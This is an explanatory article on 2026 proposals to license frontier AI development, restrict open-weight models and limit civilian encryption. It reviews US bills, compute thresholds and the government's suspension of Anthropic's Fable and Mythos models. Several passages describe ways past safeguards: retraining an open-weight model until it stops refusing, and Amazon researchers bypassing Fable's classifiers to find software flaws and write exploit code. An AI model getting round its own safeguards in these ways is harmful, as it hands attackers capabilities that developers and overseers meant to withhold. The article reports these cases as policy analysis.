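# Proposals to limit frontier AI to a few large companies, ban open-weight models and restrict civilian encryption

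## What the three proposals would restrict

The first proposal would let only a few companies, each licensed by a public authority, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The second would ban developers from publishing such models as files that anyone can download. The third would restrict encryption in private individuals' and firms' phones, computers and messaging services if the state cannot read it.

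A government could adopt any one of these proposals without the others. It could license AI companies and still let them publish their models, or it could ban publication and let any number of companies build models they keep private. Neither law would restrict encryption. Few people advocate all three. The combination appears more often as a description of what an opponent supposedly wants than as a programme anyone has openly endorsed, so it helps to ask who proposed which part when someone makes a claim about the whole package.

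### Training, weights and control

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. It is a very large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards and penalties, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. This refusal training and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs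 make up its safeguards. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model leaves the developer with a file of numbers. The file is very expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who has it can run or alter the model. Most of the argument about publishing these files follows from those facts.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send their requests to a data centre where the model runs. If a user asks for a way into a hospital's computer network, the developer may notice, because every request passes through its service. It can then refuse the request, close the account, and change the filter for every other user that night. If the model turns out to be far more dangerous than expected, the developer can withdraw it. However, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

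Now suppose the same person has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone. The request never leaves that person's computer, so the publisher never sees it. If the model refuses, the user can train it a little further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The publisher can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that host the file can take it down, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but existing copies remain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll the release back. The admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. They add that running and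 retraining the very largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Many users want open-weight models partly because the developer loses control of them. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to another company, and no provider can cut off its access or change the model it uses.

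### Open-weight and open-source AI

Most downloadable AI models are not open source, although people often call them that. For an AI system to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

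Llama 4, from the American company Meta, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, but Meta's Llama releases include code only for running the models, not for training them, and the licence restricts what users may do. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is fully open because the institute publishes the training data and training code along with the weights. Outside researchers can modify either model, but with OLMo they can also trace how training shaped the model and, in principle, retrain it from scratch.

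For a ban on publication, the important part of a model is its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that access to the weights lets others repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little to stop them. Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it. A law that covered only strictly "open source" AI would therefore miss most of the models that worry its supporters, while a law about weights would cover both OLMo and Llama.

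### One message between two phones

Encryption uses a key, which is a long number, to turn readable data into gibberish that only someone with the right key can turn back. Suppose Anna sends Ben the message "Meet at six" through a messaging app. In the simpler arrangement, Anna's phone encrypts the message and sends it to the app company's server, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to Ben's phone. Someone eavesdropping on Anna's wireless network can't read the message, but the company can, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

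End-to-end encryption takes that ability away from the company. Anna's and Ben's phones each generate two matching keys, keep one secret and give the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. Anna's phone calculates a number from her secret key and Ben's public key. Ben's phone calculates the same number from his secret key and Anna's public key. An onlooker who has only the two public keys has no practical way to calculate it. The phones use this shared number to lock and unlock the message, and the server carries only the locked text. The company may still record that Anna wrote to Ben at 4:12, but it has no readable message to hand over. Police who want to read the message must get access to one of the two phones or to an unprotected copy, such as a backup.

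"Civilian encryption" means the encryption that private people and firms use. Proposals to restrict it usually call for ways to read or check content, and seldom for limits on encryption itself. Some call for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Others call for client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks content before the device encrypts it.

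A company that offers end-to-end encryption or releases a model's weights openly gives up a power over what its users do. A court cannot make the company use a power it no longer has, so the state can only act earlier, by forbidding the company to give it up.

### A ladder of strictness

A legislature has several choices between leaving developers alone and prohibiting what they do. Five steps cover most proposals for AI models. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens to a new model if the public authority does nothing.

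| Step | What the law requires | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer discloses its safety plans, its test results and any serious incidents | The release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | The developer, an outside body or the state tests the model before release | The release goes ahead once the tests are complete |
| Power to block | The authority may stop a particular model that it judges too dangerous | The release goes ahead |
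| Licence | The developer needs permission first | The release is illegal |
| Ban | No permission is available | The release is illegal |

The biggest increase in restriction comes in moving from a power to block to a licence. With a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless the state finds a reason to stop it and acts, so a slow or understaffed office helps the developer. A licence requires the developer to satisfy the office first, so any delay keeps it waiting.

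Real proposals often combine several steps. The licensing plan that the Office of Senator Blumenthal published in 2023 would have made the licence conditional on testing before release and programmes for reporting incidents, two of the lower steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills in early December. All three would set up testing and give the government a power to block, but only one would make approval a condition of release.

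A rule's strictness depends on how much it covers as well as its height on the ladder. A ban on publishing the world's two or three most capable models would affect few developers, whereas a testing duty for every model, however small, would affect even students and hobbyists. The ladder also fits encryption only loosely. A law that requires a messaging company to keep a way in for the police bans one design outright, but the company can stay in business and still use encryption.

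### When a testing rule is called a ban

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington considered measures against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He instead called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, the training of a model on the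 outputs of a stronger one.

The benefits of open-weight models are a strong argument against a ban, which would, for example, take away the small model that a university group adapts to a minority language. That argument hardly applies to the testing rule, because Amodei speaks favourably of industry plans that would exempt less capable models entirely, and a large model that passed its tests could still be released with open weights. The objections that do apply to the rule concern cost and delay. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, raised them in August. According to Fortune (2026), he called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues and a handicap against China. In the same exchange he wrote that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", a view that Amodei's July statement does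 not express. The complaint about queues deserves an answer whether or not that attribution is fair.

The technology blog Techdirt (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's position, distinguishes between these things better than most. It accepts that there are legitimate reasons for testing but warns that a legal mandate could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. It also charges that Amodei would ban the conditions for good open-weight models while disowning a ban on the models themselves. This charge rests mainly on the action against distillation.

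In the other example, the ban is a forecast. Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* in June, after the president had signed an order for the review of AI models and members of Congress had proposed further legislation. They feared that future actions could "inadvertently or intentionally regulate or even ban open source". They may be right, but their argument that open source is secure and good for economic growth bears on whether a ban would be a mistake, not on whether a review will lead to one. Someone who supports the review and opposes a ban could accept that argument in full.

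A testing rule can sometimes fairly be called a ban. If a test required that nobody be able to strip out a model's safeguards, no present method could guarantee that an open-weight model would pass, since people with the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples. A duty to keep control after release could have the same effect. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers cannot do this to copies on other people's computers, so unless the law made an exception for those copies, publishing the weights of a model it covered would be illegal, even if the text never used the word "ban". Whether a testing rule amounts to a ban depends mainly on whether an open-weight model could pass, and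 at what cost.

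## How a licence to build frontier AI would work

A government could require a licence at several points in the development and release of a frontier model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process into three stages: the developer gets access to a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, trains the model there, and then releases it. Congress has not required a licence at any of these stages, although the Trump administration held back some models in 2026 by other means.

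### From the data centre to the customer

Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, explains the stages using the example of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft supplied the computing hardware that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Under a full licensing system, Microsoft would need a licence to host frontier model training in its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The law could also combine these licences into one, which the developer would get before training and could lose at any time afterwards. Or it could require a licence only for release, but make that licence depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

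Licensing only the release would resemble the rule for medicines, which a company may sell only after trials. But a model can do damage before its release. A thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded data centre as soon as they exist. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups before release, and they may never release some models. For these reasons, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests adding a licence for development if models become capable of large-scale harm. It notes that a regulator could license either the activity or the company. If the regulator licensed each training run or release, it would review every new model, whereas a company licence, like a bank's, would let the holder launch one model after another until the regulator revoked it.

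An applicant for a training licence would mainly have to show that nobody could steal the model. Smith lists secure buildings and hardware, limits on which employees can access the weights, and a programme for detecting staff who might leak them. Anderljung and colleagues would add a risk assessment before each new training run and a register of safety incidents. For a release licence, the developer would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and fix any problems found. Smith would also require the developer to monitor users' requests and the model's answers after release, because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

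The tests are the hardest of these conditions to write into law. An inspector can check that a server room has a lock, but nobody can yet establish with confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Smith wrote in early 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy, and that leading developers were still discovering new abilities in models they had already released. If a licence depends on an unreliable test, the office may refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones, and an applicant will have trouble proving a decision wrong.

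### The idea in 2023

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought licensing to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he testified before the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also called for standards on dangerous capabilities and for independent audits, and said new rules should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from innovating.

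Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea later that year. Their paper had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They describe three ways to enforce safety standards. The mildest is voluntary certification, which they expect to be insufficient. The next is a supervisory authority that can fine developers, but only after they break the rules. The strictest is licensing, which requires developers to get permission beforehand. They point out that American law already requires permission for some risky research as well as for finished products. For example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections.

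They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and only where other approaches seemed inadequate, and they warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted governments to invest first in tests and in staff who understood the technology, and to consider subsidies so that smaller organisations could afford to comply. They acknowledged that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. People who cite the paper as a call by the industry to license AI leave out these reservations.

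OpenAI's position and the politics around it have since changed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023 and that the federal government later came to oppose states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. By 2026, the most developed case for licences came from campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at general tasks.

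### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent American agency funded by industry fees. A commission drawn about equally from the two main parties would run the agency, which would issue three licences.

- A training licence, for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. FLOP are the basic arithmetic operations a computer carries out, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The applicant would submit a plan for managing the risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down.
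- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. The holder would have to keep track of its hardware and check who its customers are.
- An application licence, for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. The applicant would declare the product's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic for products much like those already on the books.

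The scheme also contains prohibitions that apply below the thresholds. It would ban developers from building AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Taken literally, the second ban would stop a company from using a model to write code for training its successor.

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used to train the models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so roughly a hundred of them would reach the data-centre threshold. A data centre of that size would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years at full speed, for a single training run of 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI's compute licence would therefore cover many university and company machines that could not realistically train a frontier model alone, but the low threshold would stop developers from avoiding the licence by splitting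 a large run among many small sites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which only required reports, set its threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher, at 10^20 FLOP per second.

The application licence would cover even more companies. A two-person company that built a tool for searching court decisions on top of a licensed model would have to apply, even though it hadn't trained a model itself. Products that resemble existing ones would be approved automatically, but unusual products would have to wait for approval.

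### Which models cross the line

The attraction of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts. At that point there is no model to test, so a law that licenses training has to rely on something the developer already knows. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

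For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below ControlAI's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would need a licence. The table adds a third, larger model and the higher threshold of 10^26 from the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026.

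| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | ControlAI's threshold (10^25) | FRONTIER Act's threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a fraction of the advertised total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, less than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table.

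### How the line wears away

Legislators care about what a model can do, and a compute threshold measures this less accurately as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. The 400-billion-parameter model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer could match it with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two, which is below ControlAI's threshold, so an equally capable model would no longer need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and wanted the definition to take account of more than computing power, because good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

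Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can keep a model below the licensing threshold without any general advance in methods. Anderljung and colleagues give an early example from March 2023, when researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, fell short of ChatGPT. Even so, a developer that uses distillation benefits from computation that somebody else paid for, and a threshold that counts only the developer's own training leaves that computation out.

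The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later training that the developer applies to an existing model, so a company could not lower its total by dividing the work into stages. The definition does not mention the computation used for a separate model whose answers the developer took as training data.

The same bill lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 with models that are no longer near the frontier, and raising the threshold would spare them. But if the worry is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold ought to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce, and under this bill only Congress could lower it.

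Regulators could instead test what models can do. ControlAI would combine its compute thresholds with benchmarks of general intelligence, but a developer can run a benchmark only on a model that exists. Regulators could therefore use benchmarks to decide which models need a licence for release. They would still have to base training licences on computation, money or another quantity that the developer can state in advance.

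### The American proposals of 2026

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic majority. The table gives the highest step that each proposal reaches on the ladder from the previous section.

| Proposal | Highest step | Who could build or release a model | Status in early December 2026 |
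|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Ban on superintelligence, licence for other advanced AI | At first nobody, later permit holders | Before the House |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Any developer may build, but release needs approval | New bill in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block | Any developer whose model meets federal standards | Discussion draft of 2 December |
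| FRONTIER Act | Power to block | Any developer, with duties that grow with its size | House bill of July (H.R. 9925), and a revised version without its Republican co-author |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Power to block | Any developer that takes care to prevent catastrophes | No text as of mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block | Any developer, unless the risk is imminent | Company promised changes in October |
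| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory testing | Any developer that meets the duties | Company proposal of June |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also stop all development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that laboratories would then need permits from the agency and would have to open their data centres and computer systems to it. The agency's secretary could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed. According to Wilkins, the worst offenders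 could go to prison for 20 years, companies could lose the right to exist, and employees could face ten-year bans from the industry.

The bill's definition of superintelligence separates what a company may do with a permit from what nobody may do at all. Because the definition requires only a broad range of tasks, rather than every task, a strict official might argue that existing models already qualify. Wilkins doubted whether more moderate Democrats would support the bill, and Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December.

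Those three are the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Only the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, includes a licence for release, and it would leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues say the licence would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. Their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published on 19 November, promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it,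 government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities.

Formally, that is a power to block, but the government's own tests come first, so a delay in testing would keep the developer waiting, as it would under a licence. A deadline for the tests would prevent this. For now, the sponsors face the opposite complaint. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

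### The two Obernolte–Trahan bills

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are successive versions of one project. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on the development of AI models for three years, which safety groups strongly opposed.

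In July the two representatives turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the new bill as the result of that draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the representatives dropped the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, added a third class of developer, and narrowed the override of state laws to three functions.

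Under the bill, any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The bill's licences are for these verifiers, not for the AI companies. Because the stricter duties depend on both revenue and spending, a start-up that had spent $10 billion on AI and earned almost nothing would have only the basic reporting duties.

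The power to block a model is in the bill's emergency clause, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

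By December the partnership had weakened, and Trahan had put forward a revised version that, unlike the July bill, does not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. They also report that Obernolte had not formally signed on, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

In September, Stan, relaying a Reuters report, named the leaders of the Senate talks as the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Besides giving the government the power to block, their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

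### What the companies proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. According to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements are evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare, third-party audits, and a condition on government purchasing. None of these is the licence Altman asked for three years earlier. The institute objects that the requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist, much the same gap that Smith found in 2024.

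In October, the news site Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

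The figure of 50 casualties, which critics focused on, does little to distinguish this draft from the others. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two numbers in its definition of catastrophic risk, and its emergency orders also require the risk to be imminent. Its list of dangers is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model commits without human oversight.

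The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, as described in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), the department would first have to ask a judge. If the judge took two weeks to decide, the model could stay on sale during that time. This would protect companies with safe models from a hasty or vindictive official, but it would benefit companies with dangerous models just as much.

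In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic defended the bill as a set of sensible policies that it had advocated since June. By 20 October the company had agreed to revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

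### Conditions and quotas

None of these proposals sets a maximum number of developers. ControlAI's scheme, the MONITOR Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work like a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test receives, rather than a taxi permit in a city that issues only a fixed number. They would still exclude any company without permission, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would temporarily reduce the number of companies developing advanced AI to zero. If the conditions were expensive enough, only a few companies might ever meet them. The dispute about regulatory capture is over whether that would serve the public or the companies.

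The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and the two company proposals would add duties and, in most cases, an emergency brake, but anyone could still develop frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act would allow any company that meets its standards to do so, although its power to limit the growth of capabilities could hold back every developer at once. The FRONTIER Act does make "a few large companies" a legal category, but it places the most obligations on them, so a smaller rival could train the same model with fewer obligations.

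## When the US government held back AI models in 2026

While Congress debated new powers over AI, the Trump administration used existing powers to restrict models from two companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of customers at first. Shortly before these actions, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

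### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. In the order's text,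 the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although some summaries say they come before public release. A developer that went through both stages could therefore wait well over a month to reach the public.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies can still require licences where other laws allow it, because another section leaves their existing powers untouched. The Department of Commerce, for example, has long had the power to require licences for exports.

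### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located",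 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, incorrectly describes Lutnick's letter as an executive order.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. News reports disagreed about the reason for the order because the letter cited this legal basis without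 giving supporting facts. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed a Reuters report that the government feared use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, whereas Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

The restriction was also much broader than that justification. It applied to every foreign person in the world, including an accountant in Toronto as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow, and the law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these provisions so broadly.

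Whether using a closed model from abroad counts as an export is also doubtful, since the weights never leave the data centre. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could copy Fable's abilities by distillation, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay answers that a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

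No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Who lost access

The letter did not forbid American citizens or permanent residents to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running. The privacy scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the government's real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans.

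The government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product within hours by sending a letter to one company. It could do this because Anthropic controlled every copy of the model, which would not have been true of an open-weight model.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
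| 26 June | No customers | Listed US organisations | Selected partners |
| 1 July | Public | Selected partners | Selected partners |
| 9 July | Public | Selected partners | Public |

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let listed companies and agencies use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. That order makes sense if the worry was about who could use a model, since the government could vet a short list of users but not the public. Partners abroad had to wait longer, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

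### How dangerous was the bypass?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June order, and a source familiar with the calls said that the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

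If the officials were right about the bypass, their haste is easy to defend. Anyone with an account could have used Fable to find unknown flaws in a bank's systems and write the code to attack them, and a hearing would have given attackers more time. Leicht adds in *Locked Down* that companies can offer only probable safety. They can say that successful bypasses will be few or that copying a model will take a while, but this will not satisfy an intelligence official whose job is to prevent the rare disaster.

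The published evidence suggests that this bypass gave attackers very little. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 and its own weaker Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts reached a similar one. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter arguing that other companies' models could replicate the capability. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also says that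 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

These comparisons concern what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable, so they do not show that Mythos is harmless. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. EFF therefore goes too far when it argues that nothing about Mythos is dangerous enough to justify export controls. But Mythos was already restricted to a few partners, and the reported bypass did not give the public access to its special abilities.

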